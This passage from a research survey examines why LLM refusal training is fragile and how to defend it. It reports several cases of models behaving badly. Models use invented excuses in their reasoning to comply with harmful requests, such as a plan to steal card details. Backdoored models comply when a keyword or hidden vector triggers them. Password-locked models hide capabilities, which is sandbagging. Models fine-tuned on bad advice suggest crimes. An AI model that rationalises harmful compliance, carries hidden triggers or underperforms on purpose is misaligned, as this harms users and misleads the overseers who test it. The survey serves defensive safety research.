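Extra refusal training beforehand gave little protection. When the researchers first trained Llama on about 10,000 more refusals, the success rate of attacks fell to 0%, but training on 100 harmless examples then raised it to 59.6%. Selecting the harmless examples whose effect on the weights conflicted least with safety still left the rate above 50%.

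To find out why refusal is so fragile, Guo and colleagues measured how strongly small changes in the weights affect the model's answers:

F = (1/N) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ

Here gᵢ lists how much the log-probability of the correct answer to example i changes with each weight, and N is the number of examples. The correct answer to a harmful request is a refusal. The largest eigenvalue of F, called the sharpness, is the average squared effect of a tiny step in the most sensitive direction. A high value means a small change in the weights can greatly alter the answer.

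In the original Llama model, the most sensitive direction in each part of the network accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. Refusal therefore depends on relatively few directions in the weights. Additional safety training lowered the sharpness for refusals about a hundredfold in most layers. After training on 100 harmless examples, the sharpness in part of the last layer rose again by a factor of 11.2 for refusals but only 1.2 for science questions.

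Guo and colleagues also converted the hidden state at each layer into word probabilities, to see which kind of answer was more likely at that point. After the harmless training, the signal for refusing still grew through the later layers, but the signal for complying started earlier and grew larger. They conclude that the model still detects harm but its last layers no longer turn this into a refusal, which they call a failure of routing.

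In another test, copying the last layer's hidden state from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the last hidden state almost completely determines the next token. Copying it would restore the preference wherever in the network the damage had occurred.

The repair experiments are more convincing. Ten safety examples brought attack success back to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 safety examples were enough after training on 5,000 harmless ones. A model that had forgotten what harm looks like would probably have needed more.

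How much refusal declines depends heavily on the training method. Training all of Llama's weights on 5,000 examples also lowered its score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge from 68.6% to 28.0%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. A company would notice that drop and probably not release the model. With LoRA, the model still scored 65.3% on the knowledge test but now answered 44.8% of the harmful requests. The LoRA result is more worrying because a company that tested only general abilities would see little wrong.

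The method also helps to explain an apparent disagreement with *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which found that ordinary harmless data had little effect on refusal. In one comparison, training on 100 everyday instructions left Llama 3.1 8B with an average harm score of 1.00 on a scale from 1 to 5, against 1.01 before. That experiment used LoRA on the standard model, and Guo and colleagues also found no damage to the standard models from 100 examples with LoRA. In their two Llama versions with extra refusal training, however, the same 100 examples raised attack success from 0% to 11.0% in one and 24.5% in the other.

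Refusal weakened when Wang and colleagues trained models to answer harmless requests that the models had tended to refuse. So developers who want to reduce over-refusal should probably train on refusals of harmful requests at the same time, as in MSafeTemp.

Teaching a model new languages carries a similar risk. Fine-tuning on them can weaken its safety training even when all the data are harmless, according to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026).

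### Reasoning training that undermines refusal

Deliberative alignment uses written reasoning to make refusals more reliable. But developers also train models to reason for other purposes, often with no safety examples. Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied nine open-weight models that had learned to reason from maths, science or programming problems. They came from several families and had between 0.6 billion and 32 billion weights. Some had learned by supervised fine-tuning, some by reinforcement learning and some by both.

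Yong and Bach gave each model 313 harmful requests. The attack success rate was below 5% for every model before the reasoning training and ranged from 60% to 95% afterwards.

In many cases, the model's reasoning included an excuse for answering. When a user asked one model for a plan to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, it wrote in its reasoning that this was a serious crime, but that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences. It then gave a plan. Nothing in the request suggested such a purpose. Other models supposed that the request was for a story, or that the user lived in a country where the act was legal.

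Excuses of this kind appeared in 20% to 60% of the successful attacks, depending on the model. The other attacks must have succeeded for other reasons, and the damage that Guo and colleagues describe could be one of them.

The models could still recognise harm. When Yong and Bach asked three of them to classify the same requests, the models labelled 95% to 99% as unsafe. They also had not copied the excuses from their training data. The s1.1 family of models learned to reason from only 1,000 examples. The researchers found none of the usual phrases, such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical", in those examples, so reading them all would not have warned a developer.

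To test whether the excuses contribute to harmful answers, the researchers found two directions in the hidden states of Qwen2.5 7B, the model from which the 7-billion-weight s1.1 was trained. One tracks readiness to comply, and the other tracks how harmful the model takes a request to be. They scored s1.1's hidden states along both directions. In 102 cases, an excuse raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the perceived-harm score by 2.9. When the researchers had the model rewrite the same sentence until it contained no excuse, the changes shrank to −0.2 and 0.1. Pushing the hidden states back towards perceived harm after an excuse also made the model refuse more often. This is good causal evidence, though for only one model.

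The attack success rates include some mild failures. A judge scored each answer from 1 to 5, and Yong and Bach counted anything above 1 as harmful, including vague guidance. But about 90% of the s1.1 answers in the steering experiment originally scored 3, meaning they gave an accurate outline with some specific details.

To remedy this, Yong and Bach went back to the model s1.1 was trained from and repeated the reasoning training with examples of reasoning about safety mixed in. Fifty of these examples, about 5% of the mixture, were enough for the new model to refuse more than 95% of harmful requests, with no loss in maths or science. About 37% of its safe responses still contained an excuse in the reasoning, but the model refused anyway.

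### Keeping refusals during later training

Researchers in continual learning study how a network can learn a new task without forgetting an old one. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treat safe behaviour as the old task. They trained Llama 2 7B on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that sounded harmful. Then they used LoRA to teach it school maths, Python programming or how to classify film reviews as positive or negative.

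They compared several ways of protecting the earlier training. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the weights that matter most for safety:

loss = new-task loss + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here, θᵢ is the current value of a weight, θᵢ* is its value after safety training, Fᵢ is its estimated importance for safety, and λ is the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps important weights close to θᵢ* and lets weights that hardly affect refusals change freely.

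Learning without forgetting (LwF) constrains hidden states instead of weights. For each example of the new task, it keeps the model's last hidden state close to the one the safety-trained model produced, without using any stored safety examples.

Dark experience replay (DER) keeps some old safety examples, together with the scores the safety-trained model gave to each possible next token. The new training penalises the model for departing from those scores. A-GEM also keeps examples, but uses them to check each update to the weights. If an update would make the model worse on the stored examples, A-GEM removes the part that would do so.

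| Method | Attack success after maths training | Attack success after Python training | Maths accuracy | Python accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 46.4% | 24.8% | 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 8.7% | 23.8% | 8.5% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 4.3% | 20.4% | 18.9% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 0.4% | 22.6% | 20.7% |
| DER | 0.5% | 0.5% | 22.0% | 18.9% |

The methods that replayed or checked old examples protected refusals best and only slightly reduced performance on the new skill. EWC did poorly on both measures in at least one task. The new skill also mattered, since ordinary fine-tuning on film reviews raised attack success to only 6.2%. Perhaps learning to produce short labels changes the model less than learning to write long worked solutions.

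DER's low attack success came partly from over-refusal. Alssum and colleagues measured this in a harder version of the experiment, in which 10% of the new training data was harmful. After maths training, models trained with DER refused 14.4% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, compared with 3.0% for LwF and 1.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. But LwF is safe only if the new data is mostly clean. With 20% harmful data, its attack success rose to 55.6%, while DER's was 3.5%.

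DER also needed few stored examples. With 10% harmful data, reducing them from 250 to 50 raised attack success only from 2.3% to 3.5%.

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model usually has no access to the original safety data. *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) has the model write a substitute by generating requests on a list of safety topics and then answering them. The researchers remove duplicates and irrelevant requests, and replace answers that a guard model flags as unsafe with safe ones. The resulting examples make up 10% of the new training data.

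They tested this on four models and five new tasks, including maths and medical questions. The table gives the average share of harmful answers across the tasks:

| Model | No safety data added | Aegis, a public safety dataset | Generated examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.95% | 2.53% | 0.50% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.28% | 3.62% | 0.58% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.41% | 11.78% | 10.70% |
| Mistral 7B | 45.54% | 12.81% | 13.68% |

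OLMo 2 is the only one of these models whose original safety data is public. Mixing in that data gave a rate of 0.60%, about the same as mixing in the generated examples. This is a weak test of whether generated data can replace the original, because the rate was below 1% even without safety data. Other public datasets are a riskier substitute. Aegis made OLMo 2 worse, and BeaverTails raised Llama's rate to 31.60%.

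For Llama, mixing in the model's unprocessed examples reduced harmful answers only from 6.28% to 5.91%. Discarding the flagged examples lowered the rate to 4.99%, and correcting them instead lowered it to 0.58%. Most of the improvement therefore came from teaching the model to refuse requests it had been answering, which goes beyond preserving its earlier behaviour.

More safety data did not always help. On one test after maths training, Llama's rate rose from 0.86% when generated examples made up 10% of the data to 8.07% when they made up 30%. Fang and colleagues suspect that too many generated examples add noise.

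These methods need different things in advance:

| Method | What the trainer needs | What the trainer must know about the new skill |
|---|---|---|
| DER and A-GEM | Stored safety examples | Nothing |
| EWC | Safety examples, to estimate which weights matter | Nothing |
| LwF | A copy of the safety-trained model | Nothing beyond the new training data |
| Generated examples | A list of harmful topics and a guard model | Nothing |
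| Safety reasoning examples | Examples with written reasoning about safety | That the new skill is written reasoning |

These methods are attractive for skills that are hard to predict, because nobody has to foresee the skill before the original model's release. However, they work only if whoever does the later training chooses to use them, and the original developer cannot impose them on people who download an open-weight model. They also do nothing for skills learned in context.

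They also protect old refusals but may not extend them to new skills. If a company replays English refusals while teaching a model Faroese, the English refusals should survive, but the model may still fail to refuse in Faroese. Alssum, Fang and their colleagues tested general sets of harmful requests, not requests designed to depend on the newly learned skill, so their results provide little evidence about harms that the new skill makes possible.

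### Safe behaviour on new agent tasks

An agent that still behaves safely on old tasks may behave unsafely on a new one. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* proposes that safe behaviour is harder to transfer because it depends on the task in a more complicated way.

Suppose a quadcopter has to fly to a target. If the target moves by a metre, the direct route hardly changes. But if a forbidden zone lies in between, moving the target by a metre may switch the shortest safe route from the left side of the zone to the right. A student that has seen only left-hand routes will have trouble with the new target.

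The paper captures this with the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in the best behaviour relative to the change in the task:

Lip(K) = sup ‖K(Q₁) − K(Q₂)‖ / ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖

Here Q₁ and Q₂ are mathematical descriptions of two tasks, and K(Q) is the best rule for choosing an action from the system's current state for task Q. Earlier theory links a larger constant to greater difficulty generalizing from examples.

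The theorem covers a simple linear system in which a safe agent must withstand the worst possible disturbances of limited size. Under certain technical conditions:

Lip(K_safe) ≥ c × Lip(K_unsafe), where c = α³ / (‖A‖(2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖))

‖A‖ measures how strongly the current state carries over to the next step, and ‖B‖ measures how strongly actions affect the system. ‖R⁻¹‖ is larger when some actions carry a small penalty, and α, which is at most 1, describes how closely the extremes of the other quantities coincide. If α, ‖B‖ and ‖R⁻¹‖ all equal 1, then c is 1/(6‖A‖). With ‖A‖ at 0.01, the constant for safe behaviour is more than 16 times as large as for unsafe behaviour. With ‖A‖ at 0.2, c is 0.83, which is below 1, so the theorem does not show that safety is harder. In simulations, though, the estimated constant was consistently larger for safe behaviour, even when the theorem's conditions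 did not hold.

The results for more realistic agents match the theory. On new quadcopter tasks, students of a safe teacher had about six times the error of students of an unsafe teacher when the aim was to avoid forbidden zones, and about eight times when it was to cope with disturbances. The gap was smaller for the language model that managed customer records. With a safe teacher, its error was 57% higher on new tasks than on training tasks, compared with 7% higher with an unsafe teacher.

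*Shortcuts and Boundaries*, from November 2026, is more encouraging. Besides the reworded limits and separate accounts already described, it tested whether safe behaviour carries over to quite different workflows. The agent, a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, learned by reinforcement learning with a simple penalty:

reward = task reward − λI

I is 1 if the agent broke a rule at any point in the task and 0 otherwise, and λ was set to 1. The penalty works in principle if it exceeds the extra reward that breaking a rule can bring. If the best permitted plan earns 0.6 and the best forbidden one earns 0.9, any penalty above 0.3 makes the permitted plan score higher.

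The agents trained on two kinds of task that limited their use of resources. The test used 32 new release tasks in which the rules about evidence and approval changed partway through. For example, an agent might have a valid test report, but then the owner changes the required test before publication. Agents trained with the penalty finished 89.1% of attempts without a violation, compared with 53.1% for agents trained on task success alone. Both groups did all the required work.

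In a harder version, where receiving approval itself created new obligations, the rates were 62.5% and 27.1%. In a separate test with a larger resource allowance, the agents lawfully used the extra in 93.8% of attempts, so the penalty had not simply made them timid.

Several differences in setup could explain why safety transferred better here than in the May study. The most important is probably that the November agents' instructions stated the relevant limits during both training and testing. In the customer-records experiment, the teacher's prompt contained the safety requirements, but the student received only the task description and the record of pages and actions, so it had to infer the rules from examples. An agent that has learned to follow written rules can apply that habit to a new rule, but one that has only copied particular actions may not distinguish the ones that matter.

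The form of training also differed. In imitation, a student trains on examples of what a teacher did, which usually don't include what happens after a mistake. The November agents tried their own plans and lost reward when they broke a rule. They were also larger than the customer-records student, which had 1 billion weights.

The studies also measured different things. The May paper measured how much the student's actions differed from the teacher's, so a student that found a different safe route would still have scored badly. The November paper counted actual violations.

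The findings are compatible, because safety can transfer well but still less well than skill. The November agents did all the required work on the 32 release tasks but still broke a rule or failed to finish safely in 10.9% of attempts. A useful next experiment would repeat the customer-records test with the safety requirements in the student's prompt. Until then, developers who give an agent a new kind of task have good reason to state its limits rather than rely on habits from earlier tasks.

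### Narrow training with broad effects

Later training can also change a model's behavior on subjects far removed from the training data. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When they asked it for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and counterfeiting. The original model had suggested freelance work and selling valuables.

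This effect is called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues had earlier found it in models trained to write insecure code. OpenAI found it after training on wrong answers in many other subjects, but not after training on correct answers in them. It also appeared when reinforcement learning rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers, and it was stronger in a version of that model that had never learned to refuse harmful requests.

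OpenAI traced much of the effect to a direction in GPT-4o's hidden states that is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, such as villains in fiction. Training on wrong answers made this direction more active. Adding it to the original model's hidden states produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' hidden states reduced them. Training on bad advice about one subject plausibly strengthens a general character that the model learned from pretraining text, which then affects its answers on other subjects.

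The change was easy to reverse. OpenAI took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 120 examples, the measured rate of misaligned answers was 0%. OpenAI also reports that good data unrelated to the original bad data can reverse the effect. It measured the rate by having another model score answers to a set of open-ended questions, so misbehaviour could remain in situations those questions do not cover.

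Harmless training data do not always make a model safer, however. Secure code repaired the model's conduct on unrelated questions in OpenAI's experiment, even though the code contained no refusals. But the maths and science solutions used to train the s1.1 models greatly weakened refusal. One likely reason is that secure code reversed a specific change that insecure code had caused, while the reasoning examples taught a new way of answering that the earlier safety training had never covered. A developer therefore needs to test refusals again after adding a skill, even if every new training example is correct and harmless.

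## Training on disturbed internal states instead of known failures

A developer who does not know that a model can read Faroese will not write harmful requests in Faroese to train it to refuse them. But the model turns requests in any language into hidden states, and those states determine whether it refuses. In latent adversarial training, the developer disturbs the hidden states without changing the text and trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance. If some of the disturbances resemble the effect of Faroese, the model may learn to refuse harmful requests in Faroese even though nobody thought to include any in training.

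### One step of the training

In ordinary adversarial training, the developer searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and trains the model on them. This mainly repairs the kinds of failure that the search finds, and no search can cover every possible input. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are far more possible 20-token texts than particles in the known universe.

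Latent adversarial training treats the model as two parts. The early layers, f, turn a request x into a hidden state, and the remaining layers, g, turn that state into an answer. The objective is:

min over θ of Σ max L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

Here θ is the model's weights, yᵢ is the correct answer to request i, and δᵢ is the disturbance, whose size may not exceed ε. The loss L is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. The inner part finds the most damaging disturbance within the limit, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the damage.

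Suppose a user asks for help with stalking and the model should refuse. The training program runs the request through the early layers and adds a small disturbance to the hidden state. It calculates how each number in the disturbance affects the loss, then changes those numbers to make a refusal less likely. If the disturbance exceeds ε, the program shrinks it back to that size. After several rounds, it holds the disturbance fixed and adjusts the weights so that the model refuses despite it. The program searches again at the next training step because the old disturbance may no longer be the most damaging one.

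In an example with invented numbers, a model refuses when a score exceeds 1. A harmful request in plain English scores 1.4, but an unfamiliar form of it scores 0.8 lower, at 0.6, so the model answers. Training on disturbed internal states can make the model refuse under every shift of up to 0.8, either by raising the plain request's score above 1.8 or by making later layers less sensitive, so that the same disturbance lowers the score by less than 0.4.

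A form that lowers the score by 3 would still get through, since 1.8 minus 3 is −1.2. The developer could train against shifts of 3, but then the plain request would have to score above 4. If training did this by raising every score by 2.6, a harmless request that used to score 0.5 would score 3.1, and the model would refuse it. Developers try to prevent this by also training on undisturbed harmless requests with useful answers, which works only if the model can tell harmless requests from harmful ones.

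### The first test on unforeseen failures

Earlier researchers had used the method mostly to protect image classifiers against familiar kinds of attack. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested it on failures they had left out of the training.

They planted some of these failures by tampering with the training data. Each model was given eight trojans, which are wrong responses to a specific trigger, such as a small patch in a photograph. They then trained the models further on data without the triggers. One version of this training disturbed a hidden layer. Another used ordinary adversarial training, which for text disturbed the embeddings, the numbers that represent each token before the first layer. A third version added random disturbances to the hidden layer, as a control.

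| Task | Failures left out of training | Latent training compared with ordinary adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs | 18 other kinds of attack | 68% greater improvement |
| | Trojans triggered by a patch | 68% greater improvement |
| | Trojans triggered by natural features | 1.5% greater improvement |
| Detecting descriptions of injuries in text | Misleading examples written by people | 1.1% greater improvement |
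| | Trojans | 1.0% greater improvement |
| Writing answers (Llama 2 7B) | Harmful text | Equal on one dataset, better on another |
| | Trojans | Better on one dataset, worse on another |

The percentages compare how much each method improved the trade-off between accuracy on ordinary data and resistance to the failure. The large gains were all in image classification. Gains in text classification were about 1%, and the study did not test whether Llama 2 refused disguised harmful requests, so it is only modest evidence about refusal.

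Some of the training worsened failures it had not used. Ordinary adversarial training made most versions of the image classifier more vulnerable to the 18 other attacks. In Llama 2, all three kinds of training, including latent adversarial training, strengthened some of the trojans under certain settings. A developer who checked only the failures used in training could miss this.

Casper and colleagues also found the method hard to configure, because results depended on which layer they disturbed and they had no principled way to choose ε. In the example above, the developer would have to guess whether unknown forms lower the score by 0.8 or by 3.

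### Pushing towards a particular failure

In those experiments, the disturbance only had to push the model away from the correct answer. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, aimed it at a specific harmful answer. They paired each harmful request with a refusal c and a harmful answer r, then looked for the disturbance that minimised:

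−log P(r | h + δ) − log(1 − P(c | h + δ))

Here h is the hidden state, and P is the probability the model gives to an answer. Training then used the same expression with c and r swapped, so the model learned to prefer the refusal under the same disturbance. An additional term preserved its answers to harmless requests.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on direct harmful requests and five kinds of attack that the training had not used. On average, these succeeded 19.6% of the time against the original model, 6.0% after refusal training and 1.8% after refusal training with disturbances. General knowledge accuracy fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, while the model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. The training with disturbances altered embeddings as well as hidden states, so the comparison does not show how much disturbing the hidden states helped on its own. The researchers could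 still find, by hand, requests that the model answered harmfully.

An untargeted version did about as well against some of the attacks and much worse against two. It therefore helps developers to know what kind of answer to prevent, even if they do not know what request will lead to it.

A second experiment tested this more directly, using five models that other researchers had trained to answer harmfully whenever a secret keyword appeared. Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove this behaviour without using the keywords, and scored the safety of the answers with a reward model. For one model, the score with the keyword present rose from −12.9 to −8.7 after ordinary preference training, and to 2.7 when the training also disturbed the model's internal states. Adding the disturbances worked much better than preference training alone in all five models.

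This is good evidence that a developer can train against a failure without knowing its trigger. However, the researchers used examples of harmful text to choose the disturbances, so the targeted method, like deliberative alignment, is better suited to a known harm in an unknown form than to a harm nobody has thought of. All the models had fewer than 10 billion weights.

### Effects on the refusal mechanism

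In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found that latent adversarial training made refusal more concentrated in Llama 2 7B, although training under many disturbances might be expected to spread it across several mechanisms so that no single change could disable it. They computed the differences between the model's hidden states for 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests. The two main directions accounted for about 54% of the variation in these differences in the original model, 49% after training with disturbed embeddings, and 74% after latent adversarial training.

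When the researchers removed each model's own refusal direction, the original model refused 20.4% of harmful requests, the embedding-trained model 38.1% and the latent-trained model 16.9%. The difference between the original and the latent-trained model is small enough to be due to chance, so latent training gave no clear protection against removing the model's own direction. The latent-trained model was more robust when they instead removed a direction computed from the original model.

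Harmful and harmless requests also appeared less separated in its hidden states. This could be a disadvantage in languages such as Tajik, where Ivanova found that the two already overlap. However, Abbas and colleagues tested only one model and did not compare languages.

The method is still under development. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) proposes a version that needs less computation, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls for more work on new algorithms of this kind.

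### Circuit breakers

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that targets harmful answers, because a useful reply to a request for a bomb recipe must contain the recipe, however the request is worded. The method changes the hidden states that a model produces while processing such a reply, so that the model cannot continue coherently.

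Let h₀ be the original model's hidden state for a piece of text, and h the state in the model being trained. Training minimises a weighted sum of two quantities:

for harmful text: max(0, cos(h, h₀))

for harmless text: ‖h − h₀‖

The cosine is 1 if the two states point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Training therefore turns the states for harmful text away from their original direction and keeps those for harmless text where they were. Unlike latent adversarial training, this method does not search for the worst disturbance at every step.

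Zou and colleagues tested the method on direct harmful requests and nine kinds of attack, one of them multilingual. They also measured over-refusal on ordinary user requests.

| Model | Harmful answers, average of ten tests | Harmful answers, multilingual test | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, original | 76.7% | 34.1% | 2.0% |
| – with circuit breakers | 9.8% | 7.3% | 3.4% |
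| Llama 3 8B, original | 38.1% | 19.3% | 2.2% |
| – with circuit breakers | 3.8% | 3.5% | 6.2% |

The multilingual results suggest that protection based on harmful answers can carry over to other languages. But a Mistral model given ordinary adversarial training did better on the multilingual test, at 4.7%, although its average was much worse, at 31.7%.

Protection carried over less reliably to new kinds of harm. The researchers divided their training data into six categories and trained a separate model on each. Every model did well on its own category, and its results on the others depended largely on how similar they were to the one it was trained on. Training on a broad category, such as illegal activities, helped more widely than training on cybercrime alone.

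They also tried leaving the model unchanged and using a small classifier to read its hidden states as it wrote. If the classifier flagged any token as harmful, the system stopped and printed a refusal. Across five of the tests, this lowered Llama's average rate of harmful answers from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for circuit breakers. Such a classifier comes close to the safety-capability parity that Wei and colleagues called for, since it uses the model's own internal representation of the text. But the tests did not include attacks designed to evade the classifier.

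*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) argues that the original evaluation of circuit breakers may have overestimated their resistance to attacks on a model's embeddings.

### A factor of safety for language models

Developers can also use disturbances to test a model. *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing* (Casper, 2024) takes the idea from engineering, where a building with a factor of safety of five can hold five times the greatest load its designers expect. Similarly, a developer could test a model under small changes to its hidden states or weights, which users of a closed model cannot make. If the model still refuses harmful requests, it will probably also refuse those the developer did not foresee.

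The analogy with load-testing a floor is imperfect. A floor that holds five tonnes will hold one because both loads press in the same direction. A disturbance to a model's internal state can be larger than the effect of a new language but point in a different direction, so passing one test does not guarantee passing the other. Experiments are needed to find out whether the results are related.

Che and colleagues trained 65 versions of Llama 3 8B to lose hazardous knowledge of biology, then tried to recover it with five methods that changed only the input and six that changed embeddings, hidden states or weights. In 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best input method. In 60 of the 65, it recovered at least as much as a private method from the UK's AI Security Institute, which was unknown to the researchers who had prepared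 the models.

Fine-tuning therefore usually gave a cautious estimate of what unforeseen inputs could elicit. Disturbing hidden states was less consistent. Its results correlated with those of the public input methods, but not clearly with those of the private one. Only deleting some of the weights and fine-tuning on harmless text correlated clearly with the private method. In a smaller comparison of nine models, most of them trained to refuse, Che and colleagues found no reliable correlation between the input methods and the methods that alter weights or hidden states.

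Three underlying factors explained 89% of the variation in how well the 11 methods worked across the 65 models. This makes the engineering analogy more plausible, since it suggests that quite different methods exploit related weaknesses. However, all the models came from Llama 3 8B. Another drawback of a cautious test is that a model may fail it even if no request would ever bring out the behaviour.

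Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, make the strongest case for testing of this kind. They trained altered versions of three small models to refuse normally but comply when a small, fixed vector was added at one middle layer. Tests of ordinary behaviour did not reliably distinguish the altered models from the originals, and neither did a classifier that read their hidden states. The researchers then searched for a new disturbance of the same size:

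| Model | Harmful answers to direct requests, original → altered | Harmful answers under disturbance, original → altered | Fine-tuning steps to reach 80% harmful answers, original → altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0% → 0% | 3% → 54% | 10 → 5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2% → 0% | 9% → 86% | 17 → 5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 13% → 5% | 48% → 82% | 25 → 5 |

Random disturbances of the same size produced harmful answers at most 12% of the time, so the altered models were not simply fragile. To compare disturbances of different sizes, Jiang and colleagues also calculated how much safety each one cost relative to its size:

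vulnerability = max(0, S(y) − S(y′)) / (log(1 + ‖δ‖) + 0.0001)

S is a harmlessness score, y is the normal answer and y′ is the answer under the disturbance δ. At the targeted layer, the altered models scored 2.5 to 3.1 times as high as the originals.

These models show that such a weakness can exist, but not that ordinary training produces it. Jiang and colleagues tested four released models with safety training, and only Qwen2.5 7B showed a clear effect. It complied with 16 of 60 requests when pushed in a harmful direction, compared with 8 when pushed in a random one. A version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers hardly reacted to any of the tests.

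A model may still have an ability even when a test produces no reaction. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) applied circuit breaking to password-locked models. When the lock was the only obstacle, a fixed change to the hidden states recovered 99% of the locked performance. After circuit breaking, such a change recovered none of it, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. Yet the models still performed almost as well as the original when given the password. Circuit breakers may therefore stop an ability from appearing in a test while leaving it intact for someone who finds the right prompt.

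### Comparing disturbances with new languages, encodings and skills

For languages a model knows fairly well, a bounded disturbance is a reasonable imitation. Wang and colleagues' fixed shift worked, which suggests that harmful requests in these languages lie only a limited distance from the region where the model refuses.

The disturbance can be smaller than the whole difference between two languages, because much of that difference concerns grammar and vocabulary and may have little effect on refusal. Suppose switching to Korean moves a hidden state by 10 units, but only 0.8 units of that movement are against the refusal direction. A worst-case disturbance of 0.8 units, pointing entirely against that direction, would have the same effect on the score. This assumes that the later layers respond mainly to the refusal direction, which is probably only roughly true.

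The most direct test of latent adversarial training across languages measured forgetting rather than refusal. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 2 to forget the Harry Potter books, then asked about them in Spanish. The model's familiarity score fell from 0.68 to 0.04 with a standard method and to 0.01 with disturbances. The disturbances helped, but most of the effect carried over to Spanish without them.

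The imitation fails in languages that a model barely knows, such as Tajik, because training on disturbed English requests does not teach the model to tell harmful Tajik requests from harmless ones.

Ciphers may cause a similar problem. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) examined whether requests in a substitution cipher produce the internal signal that triggers refusal in Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma 2 2B. The results are consistent with the cipher preventing that signal from forming, although the signal could exist in an unmeasured direction. If it is missing, the cipher is more like the shift of 3 in the earlier example than the shift of 0.8. A larger ε might not help, because the model has to decode the request before it can recognise any harm.

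New skills are even harder to imitate by disturbing hidden states. For skills that come from fine-tuning, testing the model after briefly fine-tuning it on harmless text imitates them more closely. Training the model to recognise harm under disturbance would not help with the new tool in the people-search example, because nothing in the individual searches indicates harm.

For languages, developers could measure the match directly by translating requests into languages left out of the safety data and recording how far the hidden states move against the refusal direction. They could then choose ε to cover most of those movements and compare refusals in those languages with and without latent adversarial training. Zulu and Hausa would be especially informative because ordinary multilingual safety training carried over less well to them.

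## Leaving out or removing the ability itself

Refusal training and latent adversarial training both try to make a model decline harmful requests. A developer can also try to keep harmful knowledge out of the model or remove it. Refusals are more reliable in some languages and encodings than in others, but a model can't provide knowledge it never learned in any of them. The developer still has to know which knowledge is dangerous, but doesn't have to predict how users will ask for it.

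### The safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much dangerous ability refusal training leaves in place. They define the safety gap as the difference in "effective dangerous capability" between a released model and the same model without its safeguards. The ideal test would put realistic dangerous questions to both versions and have experts check the answers. The researchers know of no such benchmark, and publishing one could itself be dangerous, so they multiply two simpler figures:

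effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the model's score on multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and computer security. These questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them and the score mostly reflects knowledge. Compliance is how often the model answers openly dangerous requests.

Suppose a model answers 70% of the knowledge questions correctly and complies with 5% of the dangerous requests. Multiplying these gives an effective dangerous capability of 3.5%. If removing its safeguards raised compliance to 95%, the figure would be 66.5%, a safety gap of 63 percentage points.

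Dombrowski and colleagues tested Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion weights, and found that the gap widened as models grew. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* reports in a case study that larger Llama models knew more about hazardous chemistry, and that removing safeguards increased their compliance especially sharply. Refusal training therefore has to suppress more hazardous ability in larger models, even if their refusals look equally reliable from outside.

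The measure is rough. A model that knew nothing but answered every request would still score 25% on four-option questions by random guessing. The measure also covers only subjects that have a test.

### Naming what to remove or what to keep

Casper, who proposed the factor of safety for language models, has also argued for scoping, in which a developer removes abilities that the product does not need. Safety training tends to leave the underlying abilities in place, but a model cannot misuse an ability that has been removed, even in ways that nobody discovered before release.

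Casper distinguishes active scoping, in which the developer names what to remove from a model, from passive scoping, which removes everything except what the developer names. Only passive scoping can remove abilities that nobody has thought of. Suppose a pharmacy wants a chatbot to answer questions about its opening hours and common medicines. With active scoping, its developer might remove knowledge of how to make illegal drugs. Passive scoping would also remove chess, programming and Faroese, although nobody had listed them or checked whether the model had them.

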